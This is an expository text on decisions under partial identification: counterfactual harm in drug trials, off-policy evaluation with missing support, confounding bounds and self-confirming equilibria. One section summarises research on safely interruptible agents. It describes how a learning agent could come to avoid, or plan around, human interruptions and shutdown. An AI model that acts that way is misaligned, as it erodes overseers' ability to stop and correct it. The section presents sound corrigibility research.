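In *Personalized Decision Making*, Mueller and Pearl (2022) get more information from data on people who choose their own treatments. Analysts usually distrust such data because people who choose a drug may differ from those who avoid it, but that difference is useful here.

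In the simplest example, 10 per cent of people die in each arm of a trial. The drug may do nothing, or it may save 10 per cent of people and kill another 10 per cent. A survey then finds that everybody survives when people choose for themselves whether to take the drug. If the drug did nothing, 10 per cent would have died whatever they chose. So the drug must affect some people, and those people must somehow have chosen the option that let them survive.

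Their main example has less extreme survival rates.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Survive in the trial with the drug | 49% | 49% |
| Survive in the trial without it | 21% | 21% |
| Choose the drug in the survey | 70% | 70% |
| Survive among those who choose it | 70% | 27% |
| Survive among those who avoid it | 70% | 70% |
| Share whom the drug saves | 49% | 28% |
| Share whom the drug kills | 21% | 0% |

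The trial alone is consistent with the drug killing anywhere from none to 21 per cent of either sex. Adding the survey narrows this range to a single figure for men. If all men took the drug, 49 per cent would survive. In the survey, 70 per cent of men choose the drug and 70 per cent of those survive, which already accounts for the full 49 per cent. So none of the men who avoid the drug would survive if they took it. But 70 per cent of the men who avoid it survive, and these survivors make up 21 per cent of all men. The drug would therefore kill exactly 21 per cent of men, the most the trial allows. By the same reasoning, none of the men who choose the drug would survive without it.

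The drug kills none of the women, because those who avoid it would all survive if they took it, and those who choose it would all die without it.

Dawid and Senn, who oppose using such results, explain why the method works. The choice a person would make if left alone is a covariate, which the trial does not record but the survey does. The trial's survival rate without the drug is an average over people who would choose the drug and people who would avoid it. The survey shows how the second group does without the drug, which leaves one unknown:

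$$P(\text{survives without} \mid \text{would choose}) = \frac{P(\text{survives without}) - P(\text{avoids and survives})}{P(\text{chooses})}.$$

Men who choose the drug would have a survival rate of $(0.21 - 0.21)/0.7 = 0$ without it. A matching formula gives the survival rate that people who avoid the drug would have with it. The analyst can then apply the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds within each group. These give an exact result only if, in each group, everyone or no one would survive under at least one of the two options. In another of Dawid and Senn's examples, with the same trial but different choices, the share of people whom the drug kills could be anything from 0 to 12 per cent.

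With data from the trial alone, an agent that counts harms more than 2.33 times as much as benefits has a permanent preference gap about treating women and another about treating men. Adding the survey data closes both gaps, and every such agent then prefers to give the drug to all women and no men.

This works only if the people in the trial and the survey are alike, including in what they would choose, and if a drug has the same effect on a person whether or not they chose it. Mueller and Pearl acknowledge that medical researchers rarely assume this, since joining a trial can affect how patients respond. Dawid and Senn find it very implausible. They point to TARGET, a study of arthritis drugs in which some centres compared lumiracoxib with naproxen and others compared it with ibuprofen. The two halves had almost the same design, but their patients differed at the start, and patients on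 lumiracoxib had different results in each half. A trial and a market survey would probably differ more.

### Whether harm should affect the decision

Mueller and Pearl think these findings should change what doctors and patients do. In their view, a woman can take the drug without hesitation, but a man should worry about a 21 per cent chance that it will kill him, even though the trial found the same average benefit for both sexes. They add that if doctors found a marker for the men the drug would kill, and withheld the drug from those men, 70 per cent of men would survive.

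Dawid and Senn call this approach "dangerously misguided". They would treat a patient whenever treatment raises the chance of recovery, which a trial can measure as the difference between two rates. A doctor who counts harms three times as much as benefits, and does not know which men would choose the drug, will give it to none of them. Then 21 per cent of the men survive, when 49 per cent could have. Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how this could be ethical.

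That comparison counts only survivors, so it assumes that $\lambda$ is 1. A man who simply wants to live has a 49 per cent chance with the drug and a 21 per cent chance without it, however those chances break down into people saved and people killed. A doctor may believe that killing a patient is worse than failing to save one, but the extra weight on harm must then reflect something other than the patient's interest in surviving, such as her responsibility for what she does. For a patient who cares only about survival, Dawid and Senn seem to be right.

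Dawid has also long objected to potential outcomes themselves. If a patient's recovery depends partly on chance, or on events after treatment, there may be no fact about what would have happened to him under the treatment he did not get. Dawid argues that such facts make sense only if the present state of the universe determines everything that follows. Even then, nobody has the information needed to use them. On this view, an agent whose values depend on $h$ cares about a quantity that does not exist.

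Aaron Sarvet and Mats Stensrud argue that decisions can be made without the concept of counterfactual harm, though they don't reject counterfactual language. In *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023), they contrast counterfactual harm with "interventionist" harm, which occurs when a treatment makes the average outcome worse in some group. Mueller and Pearl replied that doctors need the counterfactual approach because they would miss the danger to men if they used the interventionist one. In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), Sarvet and Stensrud answer that this happens only if the analyst ignores what the men would choose. Taking the drug raises the death rate by 70 percentage points among men who would avoid it and lowers the rate by the same amount among men who would choose it. The men's choice is thus the marker that Mueller and Pearl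 hoped doctors would find, and 70 per cent of men already survive when they choose for themselves.

Sarvet and Stensrud also prove a general result for cases where the trial can legitimately be combined with data on choices. The combined data are enough to show that some counterfactual harm occurs exactly when they are enough to show that the treatment is worse on average for the people who would choose it or for the people who would avoid it. This removes the main reason for thinking that only counterfactual analysis can detect a dangerous treatment. But the result concerns whether harm exists, and an agent with a high $\lambda$ also needs to know how much there is. In the trial with recovery rates of 50 and 60 per cent, neither counterfactual analysis nor the comparison of averages detects any harm, yet an agent with $\lambda = 2$ still cannot rank the options.

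### Three treatments

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, add an objection that arises when there are more than two treatment options. In their invented example, patients with latent tuberculosis can have no treatment, strong antibiotics or weak antibiotics.

| Option | Results, from worst to best |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die, 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively resistant tuberculosis, 1/2 recover with side effects |
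| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop tuberculosis resistant to weak antibiotics, 1/6 recover without side effects |

The outcomes, ranked from worst to best, are death, extensive resistance, resistance to weak antibiotics, latent disease, recovery with side effects and recovery without them. Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics help between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients and harm the rest. Weak antibiotics do the same compared with strong ones. So a doctor who switches whenever a treatment helps at least as many people as it harms could go from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones. But weak antibiotics leave between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients worse off than no treatment would, so by the same rule she should then go back to no treatment.

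Sawant and Stensrud trace the problem to a rule that counts harms but ignores their size, so sparing someone side effects counts as much as saving a life. The cycle does not arise with only two possible outcomes, where all harms are the same size.

The problem also does not arise if an agent measures harms by their size and then multiplies them by $\lambda$. Nobody can lose more by going straight from A to C than they lose in total by going from A to B and from B to C. So if both steps are worth taking when losses count extra, going straight from A to C is worth it too. The example is therefore an objection to counting harms, but not to asymmetric utilities as such. An agent that measures harms by size must put a number on each outcome. Interventionist analysis also requires this, and Sawant and Stensrud show that different numbers can put their three treatments in any order.

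### Harm when outcomes depend on chance

Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, offer a way to avoid Dawid's objection to determinism. In their models, a person's outcome can remain a matter of chance even after every cause is fixed, and the outcomes with and without treatment are then independent. If no hidden causes affected recovery in the trial, everyone would have a 50 per cent chance of recovery without treatment and a 60 per cent chance with it. The share harmed would then be $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$, and an agent would prefer to treat everyone if $\lambda$ were below 1.5.

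However, a trial cannot rule out hidden causes. Watson and Beckers prove that a model that allows for them permits the same combinations of potential outcomes as a deterministic one, so $h$ can again be anything from 0 to 0.4. In their case study on treatment decisions, trial data alone justify treatment up to a $\lambda$ of 2.33 but do not settle the decision at 3.

Assuming that hidden causes never make an outcome certain narrows the range of $h$. If everyone's chance of recovery, with or without treatment, is between 10 and 90 per cent, then $h$ in the trial is between 0.08 and 0.32. Treating everyone is then better if $\lambda$ is below about 1.31 and worse if it is above 2.25. Data can sometimes refute such an assumption but cannot confirm it, because a model in which hidden causes determine every outcome fits the same results. An agent with no other reason to accept the assumption still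 has a gap at any $\lambda$ above 1.25.

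## What records of other policies can show

Most records come from the ordinary work of organisations, such as a hospital treating patients or a website picking articles to show, rather than from trials in which researchers decide in advance how often people get each treatment. Each record contains a situation, an action and its result. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Off-policy evaluation uses records made under one policy, the logging policy, to estimate how well another, the target policy, would have done. Analysts can therefore learn about a policy without anybody trying it, which is useful when a bad policy could hurt people.

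### Reweighting the records

For example, a help desk can answer a certain kind of complaint by sending instructions, phoning the customer or giving a refund. It chose among these at random and recorded a reward of 1 for a satisfied customer and 0 for a dissatisfied one. Its manager wants to know what share of customers the target policy would satisfy.

| Action | Probability, logging policy | Probability, target policy | Weight | Average reward |
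|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.4 |
| Phone call | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.6 |
| Refund | 0 | 0.3 | none | unknown, between 0 and 1 |

The records contain more instructions and fewer phone calls than the target policy would produce. She can correct for this by weighting each record by the probability of its action under the target policy divided by its probability under the logging policy. A thousand records will include about 360 customers whom instructions satisfied and 60 whom a call satisfied. The weighted total is $360 \times 0.22 + 60 \times 5$, or about 380, and dividing by 1,000 gives an estimate of 0.38.

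In general, let $\mu(a \mid x)$ be the probability that the logging policy takes action $a$ in situation $x$, let $\tau(a \mid x)$ be the same probability for the target policy, and let $q(x, a)$ be the average reward. The importance-weighted estimate from $n$ records is

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\tau(a_i \mid x_i)}{\mu(a_i \mid x_i)}\, r_i.$$

Action $a$ turns up in situation $x$ with probability $\mu(a \mid x)$, so the average value of this estimate is

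$$E[\hat V] = E_x \sum_{a:\,\mu(a \mid x) > 0} \mu(a \mid x)\,\frac{\tau(a \mid x)}{\mu(a \mid x)}\, q(x,a)$$

$$= E_x \sum_{a:\,\mu(a \mid x) > 0} \tau(a \mid x)\, q(x,a).$$

The logging probabilities cancel, leaving a sum that equals the target policy's true value if it includes every action the target policy takes. But the sum includes only the logging policy's support, meaning the actions that policy takes with positive probability in that situation. The estimate is therefore sure to be unbiased (right on average) only if the logging policy supports every action the target policy takes, a condition statisticians call overlap or positivity. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) prove in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* that when this condition fails, the estimate leaves out exactly the expected reward from the unsupported actions.

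The help desk never gave refunds. If $m$ is the average reward refunds would have brought, the target policy's value is $0.38 + 0.3m$. Since $m$ is between 0 and 1, that value is between 0.38 and 0.68. These are Manski's bounds again, with refunds as the missing cases. The estimate still converges to 0.38 because it counts every refund as having zero reward.

Zero need not be the worst reward. If the manager had scored satisfied customers 0 and dissatisfied ones −1, the same formula would have converged to −0.32, which is 0.68 on the original scale. An arbitrary choice of scoring determines whether the estimate treats every refund as a failure or as a success. Because the existing policy satisfies 42 per cent of customers, the scoring also determines which policy the manager chooses. The target policy is actually better if $m$ is above about 0.13 and worse if it is below. An agent that considers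 every $m$ from 0 to 1 possible has a permanent preference gap between the two policies.

The average weight measures how much is missing. It is 1 when overlap is complete, but here it is $0.9 \times 0.22 + 0.1 \times 5 = 0.7$. The shortfall comes from the 30 per cent of cases in which the target policy would give a refund. Some analysts divide the estimate by the average weight, which gives 0.54 here. The result then doesn't depend on the scoring, but this method assumes that refunds would do as well as the target policy's mixture of the other two actions.

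### Rare actions and absent ones

Phone calls were rare in the records and refunds were absent, so more records help only with the calls. The typical sampling error in the estimate is about 0.04 with a thousand records and about 0.004 with a hundred thousand. If the desk had phoned only one customer in a thousand, each call would have a weight of 500, and the manager would need roughly a hundred times as many records for the same precision. The range of 0.3 that comes from the refunds would stay the same however many records she had.

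She also needs to know the logging probabilities. If the desk gave each customer a refund with probability one in a thousand, a thousand records would still have a 37 per cent chance of containing no refunds, so an action's absence from the records does not prove that it had zero probability.

Analysts often cap large weights. With a cap of 2, the help desk estimate would converge to 0.20. It would vary less from sample to sample, but it would understate the value of phone calls and still include no information about refunds. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, a survey by Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), calls it a common misdiagnosis to treat absent support as merely noisy data. The opposite mistake is to treat rare actions as absent, which throws away information. If the manager ignored her records of phone calls, the range for the target policy would grow from 0.38–0.68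 to 0.08–0.88.

Both problems get worse when a policy acts many times, because the weight of a sequence is the product of the weights of its steps. If the logging policy takes an action half the time and the target policy always takes it, each step where the logging policy took that action has a weight of 2. A sequence of 20 such steps has a weight of $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576. Only about one in a million recorded 20-step sequences matches the target policy at every step, and all the others have a weight of zero.

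Smaller differences between policies have the same effect over longer sequences. Chen and colleagues show that when the steps are independent and alike, the average squared weight, which governs the noise in the estimate, grows exponentially with the number of steps. If the average is 1.1 at each step, it reaches almost 14,000 after a hundred steps.

Actions missing from the records also affect a larger share of long sequences than of short ones. If the target policy has a 5 per cent chance of taking such an action at each step, 64 per cent of its 20-step sequences contain at least one, and none of those sequences can appear in the records. The other 36 per cent could still appear, though that share approaches zero as the sequences get longer. The survey therefore overstates the problem when it claims that a single gap makes the two policies' distributions over sequences mutually singular,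 which would mean that they had essentially no sequences in common.

### Three responses to missing actions

Organisations often have good reasons never to take some actions. Clinical guidelines rule out certain treatments for certain patients, and advertising systems may never show some ads outside fixed criteria, as Tamano (2025) points out in *DOLCE*. A shop with a huge catalogue will never recommend most of its products.

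These gaps are especially dangerous when a learner searches many policies for the one with the highest estimate. In an example from Sachdeva and colleagues, rewards run from −1 to 0, a good policy is worth −0.1 and a bad one is worth −0.7. If the bad policy takes unsupported actions 60 per cent of the time and they all earn −1, its other actions contribute only −0.1 to its value. The importance-weighted estimate counts only those other actions, so both policies get the same estimate even with unlimited data.

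One remedy is to forbid the learner from taking unsupported actions and rescale the probabilities of the others. The help desk would then send instructions 29 per cent of the time, phone 71 per cent of the time and satisfy 54 per cent of customers. The records identify that last figure, but it describes the rescaled policy, not the original one. The learner will also never choose refunds, even if they would work best.

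An analyst can fill in a reward for each unsupported action, meaning one that the recorded policies never take. This can be the lowest possible reward or a prediction from a statistical model fitted to the records. The error in the target policy's estimated value is then how often that policy takes unsupported actions, multiplied by the average error in the filled-in rewards. A model helps if the patterns it finds in the records also hold for unsupported actions.

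Finally, the learner can consider only policies that take unsupported actions at most a fraction $\kappa$ of the time, and use the average weight to check this. This limits the error to $\kappa$ times the range of rewards and requires no model.

Sachdeva and colleagues tested the remedies on a set of labelled images and a set of credit-card transactions. They kept only the rewards for actions a logging policy had chosen, and made that policy leave out more and more actions. Plain importance weighting got worse as support shrank, and did especially badly when they shifted the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0]. Forbidding unsupported actions also did poorly. Limiting the policies did well on both datasets, as did combining weighting with a model. Giving the model fewer input features made every method that relied on it do much worse, but did not affect limiting the policies.

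They therefore recommend limiting the policies, which seems sensible if the model is doubtful. But the learner still has to choose $\kappa$. When nobody has set a tolerance for risk, the researchers choose it using the logging policy's least frequent actions as stand-ins for the ones it never took. That could be too optimistic if the logging policy left out those actions because they were worse. In the tests, the researchers could check against rewards they had hidden themselves, but a help desk that has never given a refund has no record of how refunds turn out.

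### Pessimism without learning

Filling in the lowest possible reward is a form of pessimism. Sachdeva and colleagues defend it by arguing that the logging policy's designer probably avoided actions that do badly. A pessimistic manager scores refunds at zero, values the target policy at 0.38, and so keeps the existing policy, which is worth 0.42.

She has made a choice without learning anything about refunds. Her belief set still allows $m$ to be anything from 0 to 1, and an optimist with the same records would score refunds at 1 and switch. Pessimism removes her preference gap only by replacing Bewley's rule with the maximin rule.

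Pessimism guarantees her that a policy with a worst-case value of 0.42 will satisfy at least 42 per cent of customers on average, as long as the future resembles the records. But like the maximin planner who gave everyone treatment A, she will get no new evidence about the option she avoids. Whether she should try some refunds in order to learn is a separate decision.

### Evidence from similar situations

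If the logging policy took an action in some situations but not in others, an analyst can assume that similar situations have similar results. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, first split the target policy's value into the part that the records identify and the part that comes from unsupported actions. They then bound the second part by assuming that the average reward from an action, $q(x)$, cannot change faster than a fixed rate $L$ as the situation changes:

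$$|q(x) - q(x')| \le L \cdot d(x, x'),$$

where $d$ is a measure of the distance between situations. Each supported situation $x'$ then implies that the average reward at an unsupported situation $x$ is at least $q(x') - L \cdot d(x, x')$ and at most $q(x') + L \cdot d(x, x')$. The analyst keeps the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit.

Suppose the help desk did give refunds, but only on orders up to £50, and refunds on £50 orders satisfied 70 per cent of customers. If satisfaction cannot change by more than 0.2 percentage points per pound, refunds on £100 orders would satisfy between 60 and 80 per cent. For £400 orders, the calculated limits are 0 and 140 per cent, so the £50 records do not narrow the range at all. Khan and colleagues prove that their bounds are the tightest possible under this assumption, so even unlimited records would leave a range of possible values.

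The researchers tested the method on records from Yahoo's front page in May 2009, when the site picked featured articles at random. They discarded records to imitate a logging policy that showed only promising articles to visitors who seemed unlikely to click. They then evaluated policies that would show more of those visitors the full range of articles. Between 4 and 17 per cent of cases lacked overlap. With $L = 1$, the intervals were 73.5 to 91.5 per cent narrower than those obtained by assuming only that click rates lie between 0 and 1. The improvement was smallest where the most cases lacked overlap. A model's predictions, used without bounds, overestimated the click rate.

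These gains depend on $L$, and records can show only that a proposed $L$ is too small. If rewards change steeply between supported situations, a low $L$ must be wrong. But rewards may change even more steeply outside those situations, so no amount of data can confirm that an $L$ is large enough. Khan and colleagues suggest starting from the decision and working out which values of $L$ would justify it. For example, a website that wants a click rate of at least 4.5 per cent from one of their policies can be confident of getting it if $L$ is at most 0.5. The site then has to use historical data and knowledge of the subject to judge whether that limit is plausible.

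Tamano uses earlier situations instead of similar ones. Suppose a guideline forbids a drug for patients whose blood pressure is low today. Some patients who had the same reading as them last month have a higher reading today and get the drug, so the drug has support given last month's reading. Tamano's method calculates the weights from that earlier reading and combines them with a model of the rewards. The estimate is unbiased if the model's error doesn't depend on today's reading once the earlier reading and the treatment are fixed. Tamano reports substantial improvements in experiments, particularly when many people lack support. But nobody has observed the drug's effect on patients with low pressure today, so the records cannot show whether the model's error is the same for them.

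### Two policies with the same blind spot

An agent may be able to rank two policies without knowing the value of either. Suppose a rival to the help desk's target policy would send instructions to half of customers, phone 20 per cent and give refunds to 30 per cent. Its value is $0.32 + 0.3m$, compared with $0.38 + 0.3m$ for the target policy. Their ranges, 0.32–0.62 and 0.38–0.68, overlap, but the target policy is better by 0.06 whatever $m$ is. An agent that follows Bewley's rule therefore prefers the target policy and has no preference gap.

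*Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (Li, 2026), a Microsoft working paper that has not been peer reviewed, applies this idea to software agents that choose tools for tasks such as reading documents or closing support tickets. Li stresses that an agent may be allowed to use a tool that the logging policy never tried, and that this permission is no evidence of how well the tool works. When Li kept three tools out of the logs in a simulated office, the records did not identify the value of two policies that relied on them.

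If rewards lie between $l$ and $u$, the range of possible differences between two policies $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ has width

$$W = (u - l)\, E_x \sum_{a:\,\mu(a \mid x) = 0} |\tau_1(a \mid x) - \tau_2(a \mid x)|.$$

The width is zero if the two policies take each unsupported action equally often in every situation. Li therefore lets a new policy differ from the existing one only where the records cover both policies' choices.

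In five runs on public questions that test whether an agent picks the right tool, this method always identified the difference between the two policies but never the value of either one. Replacing every untried tool with doing nothing left a range 0.21 wide, presumably because the existing policy still used such tools. Identification did not make the estimates precise, and in all 15 of Li's runs on these questions, the sampling error was too large to certify that the new policy was an improvement.

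### When the records omit what the decision-maker knew

All these methods assume that the records include everything that influenced both the choice of action and its result. Suppose half the patients in a hospital are robust and half are frail, but the records don't show which. Whether or not they get a drug, 80 per cent of robust patients and 40 per cent of frail ones recover. Doctors give the drug to 90 per cent of the robust patients and 10 per cent of the frail ones. The records show that half of all patients got the drug and that 76 per cent of these recovered. Importance weighting therefore predicts a recovery rate of 76 per cent if everyone gets the drug, when the true figure is 60. Some patients in each group got the drug and some didn't, so the error comes from hidden confounding, not missing support, and a larger sample would not correct it.

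*Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Kallus and Zhou, 2020) reports bounds in such cases. The analyst assumes that the hidden information changes the odds of an action by at most a factor of $\Gamma$ from the odds in the records, so $\Gamma = 1$ means no hidden confounding. In the hospital, the odds of getting the drug are even in the records but nine to one for robust patients, so the right value is 9. Applying the same assumption to this single decision with $\Gamma = 9$ puts the recovery rate with the drug between 42 and 87 per cent. With $\Gamma = 2$ the range is 64 to 82 per cent, which is narrower but excludes the true rate. The analyst could not have learned from the hospital's records that 2 was too low.

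Kallus and Zhou study decisions that continue indefinitely. They compare how much time each policy spends in each state in the long run, which avoids multiplying weights over endless sequences. They prove that their bounds are the tightest the data and assumptions allow, and that the estimates converge to those bounds as records accumulate.

To get useful bounds, they assume that past actions do not influence the hidden factor, which might be, for example, a patient's fixed background or something redrawn at random each time. Without some such restriction, the analyst might have to be "infinitely conservative". They also assume that the process keeps returning to its states, which rules out a permanent shutdown.

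### Learning as if nobody interrupts

An agent that learns by trial and error has a similar problem with its own records if people sometimes take control of it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes for a reward of 0.6 or go outside and carry boxes in for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and a person then has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. This lowers the average reward for going outside to 0.5, so the robot may learn to stay indoors, even though its designers wanted it to carry boxes. Deleting the interrupted episodes from its records is likely to introduce another bias.

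Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's policy. The robot's experience then comes from a mixture of its own policy and the one that people impose, and it has to learn from this mixture how well it would do without interruptions. This is an off-policy problem, and a common method called Q-learning can solve it. The agent keeps an estimate $Q(s, a)$ of the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$. After receiving a reward $r$ and arriving in state $s'$, it moves this estimate towards

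$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

where $\gamma$ is the weight it gives to the next step. A related method called Sarsa uses the action $a'$ that the agent actually takes next, and moves the estimate towards

$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', a').$$

Suppose that once the robot is outside, carrying a box is worth 1 and turning back is worth 0. If people force the robot to turn back half the time, Sarsa estimates the value of being outside at 0.5 on average. Q-learning estimates it at 1, because it uses the value of the best available action even when the robot has to take another one. Q-learning's estimate stays at 1 only if the records show that the robot turned back. If they showed that it tried to carry a box and got nothing, Q-learning would also lower its estimate for carrying boxes.

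Q-learning still needs data on every action it evaluates. If people always interrupted the robot outside, it would never carry a box and could not learn what carrying one is worth. Orseau and Armstrong therefore require the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, despite the interruptions. The probability of interruption can reach 1 only in the limit, while the agent's random exploration fades to zero.

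In one schedule that works, the exploration rate on the $n$th visit to a state is $c/\sqrt{n}$ and the probability of interruption is at most $1 - c'/\sqrt{n}$, where $c$ and $c'$ are positive constants no greater than 1. The chance of exploring without interruption is then at least $cc'/n$. Since the sum $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$ grows without limit, the agent keeps trying every action. The proof also needs a finite number of states, bounded rewards, suitable learning rates and a way to get from any state to any other.

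Under these conditions, the agent's own policy converges to the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Orseau and Armstrong call such an agent safely interruptible. They say that Sarsa qualifies after a simple modification, and that even an idealised agent too powerful for any computer to run can qualify in deterministic environments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), presents the result as a new approach to corrigibility, the problem of building agents that do not resist correction.

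A safely interruptible agent may earn less than one that plans around interruptions. In another of their examples, an agent can earn 0.9 per step in a place where nobody interrupts it, or 1 per step in a place where people may. Each step counts half as much as the one before, so the first plan is worth 1.8 and the second would be worth 2 without interruptions. If people interrupt at least half the time, the second plan is worth at most 1.75. An agent that maximises its actual reward therefore takes the first plan, while a safely interruptible agent takes the second because it ignores the possibility of future interruptions.

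The agent can learn what would have happened without an interruption from the occasions when nobody interrupted it. It must also be able to resume after an interruption, because the proof requires it to keep returning to every state. The result therefore applies to a robot that somebody carries back inside, but not to one that somebody switches off permanently.

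## What an agent learns from its own choices

The help-desk manager had to work with records that an earlier policy had produced. An agent that chooses its own actions can collect missing evidence by trying something unfamiliar, but it loses reward if the familiar action would have yielded more. An agent that weighs this potential loss correctly may stop trying an action while still unsure how good it is, and it then gets no more evidence about that action, however long it continues.

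### A seller who gives up on the better price

Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied a seller who does not know how demand depends on price. Each price is like one arm of a slot machine, because she sees how customers respond to a price only when she charges it. Rothschild showed that a seller who follows the best possible plan can still end up charging the worse price forever.

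*Learning and self-confirming long-run biases* (Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple version. At the low price, nine customers in ten buy. At the high price, either eight in ten buy or nobody does, and the seller initially thinks these are equally likely. Suppose each sale brings a profit of 4 at the low price and 6 at the high one. The low price then earns an average of 3.6 per customer, and the high price earns either 4.8 or nothing.

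A single sale at the high price would prove that it works. Let $p$ be the seller's probability that it works, and let $\delta$ be her discount factor, meaning that profit from the next customer counts $\delta$ times as much as profit from this one. Trying the high price once more is better than giving up on it if

$$4.8p + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,(0.8p)(1.2) > 3.6.$$

The first term is the expected profit from this customer. The second is the chance of a sale, multiplied by the extra 1.2 per customer that the seller would earn from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, she should try the high price if $p$ is above about 0.27. It starts at 1/2, so she tries the high price on the first customer. If that customer refuses, $p$ falls to 1/6 and she returns to the low price permanently. But even when the high price works, one customer in five refuses it, so she has a 20 per cent chance of abandoning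 the better price after the first customer.

A seller with a discount factor of 0.99 would give up only after three refusals in a row, which reduces the chance of this mistake to 0.8 per cent. No discount factor below 1 reduces it to zero, because after enough refusals another attempt isn't worth its cost.

### Beliefs that nothing contradicts

The seller who has gone back to the low price expects nine customers in ten to buy, and nine in ten do. She also thinks the high price would probably sell nothing. This belief is false, but she never finds out because she never charges the high price.

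In what economists call a self-confirming equilibrium, each agent does what seems best given its beliefs. Those beliefs are right about everything the agent observes, but they may be wrong about what it would observe if it acted differently. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine introduced the term in 1993, and Pierpaolo Battigalli had defined a similar idea in 1987.

For a single agent, let $F(a, \theta)$ be the distribution of outcomes that action $a$ produces if $\theta$ is the true model of the world. An action $a^*$ and a belief $\mu^*$ form a self-confirming equilibrium, when the true model is $\bar\theta$, if

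$$\mu^*\big(\{\theta : F(a^*, \theta) = F(a^*, \bar\theta)\}\big) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad a^* \in \arg\max_a V(a, \mu^*).$$

The first condition requires the agent to be certain that the true model is among those that predict what it sees when it takes $a^*$. These models form an identified set, as with the health register, but here the set depends on the agent's action. The second condition requires $a^*$ to have the highest single-period value, ignoring what the agent might learn.

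In a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, each agent's action is best given what the others actually do. The two ideas coincide if agents see their own payoffs and every action gives them the same information. A bettor at a horse race sees which horse won no matter which one they backed, so they can learn that they have been backing the wrong horse, but the seller's information depends on her price.

### Unknown odds and the status quo

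Many people prefer a gamble with known odds to one with unknown odds. This attitude, which economists call ambiguity aversion, makes untried actions less attractive. In *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty*, Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2015) work out how this affects the set of equilibria.

In their model, members of large populations meet at random to play the same game over and over. After each game, a player gets some message about what happened, such as their own payoff. A player who keeps using one strategy eventually learns how often each message follows it. The player values a strategy $s$ at

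$$V(s) = \phi^{-1}\!\left(\int \phi\big(U(s,\sigma)\big)\,\mu(d\sigma)\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is one way the opponents might be playing, $U(s,\sigma)$ is the expected payoff of $s$ against it, and $\mu$ is the player's belief about $\sigma$. If $\phi$ is a straight line, this is ordinary expected utility. If $\phi$ is concave, so that it flattens out as payoffs rise, the player marks a strategy down when its expected payoff is uncertain. As $\phi$ becomes more and more concave, the formula approaches the rule that values each option by its worst case.

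In one example, a player can take a sure payment or guess whether an opponent will show heads or tails. In the low-stakes game, a right guess earns 2 and a wrong guess earns 1. In the high-stakes game, a right guess earns 4 and a wrong guess earns 0. Suppose the sure payment is 1.25 and the opponents show heads half the time, so that guessing earns an average of 1.5 in the low-stakes game and 2 in the high-stakes game. A player who has not tried a game might think that its opponents either all show heads or all show tails, with equal probability. For an ambiguity-averse player, no other belief makes the game look worse.

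| How the player treats unknown odds | Sure payment | Low stakes, untried | High stakes, untried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, $\phi(U) = U$ | 1.25 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Moderate aversion, $\phi(U) = \sqrt{U}$ | 1.25 | 1.46 | 1 |
| Worst case only | 1.25 | 1 | 0 |

Someone who has played the low-stakes game for years knows that it is worth 1.5, however they feel about unknown odds. An expected-utility player therefore moves to the high-stakes game. A player moderately averse to unknown odds may stay, because 1.5 is more than the 1 they think the untried high-stakes game is worth. The same player would not stay with the sure payment, because the low-stakes game looks better even before they have tried it. A player who considers only the worst case may stay with any of the three options.

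The theorem generalises this pattern. If players see their own payoffs, every self-confirming equilibrium remains one when the players become more ambiguity averse, and new ones may appear. The proof compares a player's usual strategy $s^*$ with an alternative $s$. Write $V_\psi$ for the values of the less averse player and $V_\phi$ for those of the more averse one. Then

$$V_\phi(s^*) = V_\psi(s^*) \ge V_\psi(s) \ge V_\phi(s).$$

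The first step holds because experience has removed all uncertainty about the average payoff of $s^*$, so aversion does not lower the value of $s^*$. The second holds because the less averse player was already content with $s^*$. The third holds because more aversion can only lower the value of $s$ when beliefs stay the same. Battigalli and colleagues call the result a kind of "status quo bias".

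The bias disappears if players can commit to a random choice. A player who flips a coin to choose between heads and tails in the high-stakes game earns 2 on average, however the opponents play, so no player would accept less. The commitment has to be binding because an ambiguity-averse player may not want to follow the coin once it has landed.

The result also depends on players seeing their payoffs. If the player never finds out what their guesses earn, they learn nothing from years of guessing, and a familiar game has no advantage over an untried one. In that version of the example, a worst-case player always takes the sure payment and an expected-utility player never does, so greater aversion no longer just adds equilibria. An agent that cares about outcomes it cannot observe is likewise unable to learn from experience how its choices affect them.

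### How aversion stops experiments

Learning leads to these equilibria. Fudenberg and Levine had shown that populations of long-lived agents, who experiment mainly when young, come close to a self-confirming equilibrium. The 2019 paper by Battigalli and colleagues extends the analysis to a single ambiguity-averse agent that faces the same decision indefinitely, cares about the future and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. If the agent plans sensibly and its beliefs allow for some model that predicts what it sees, its actions and beliefs converge to a self-confirming equilibrium with probability one.

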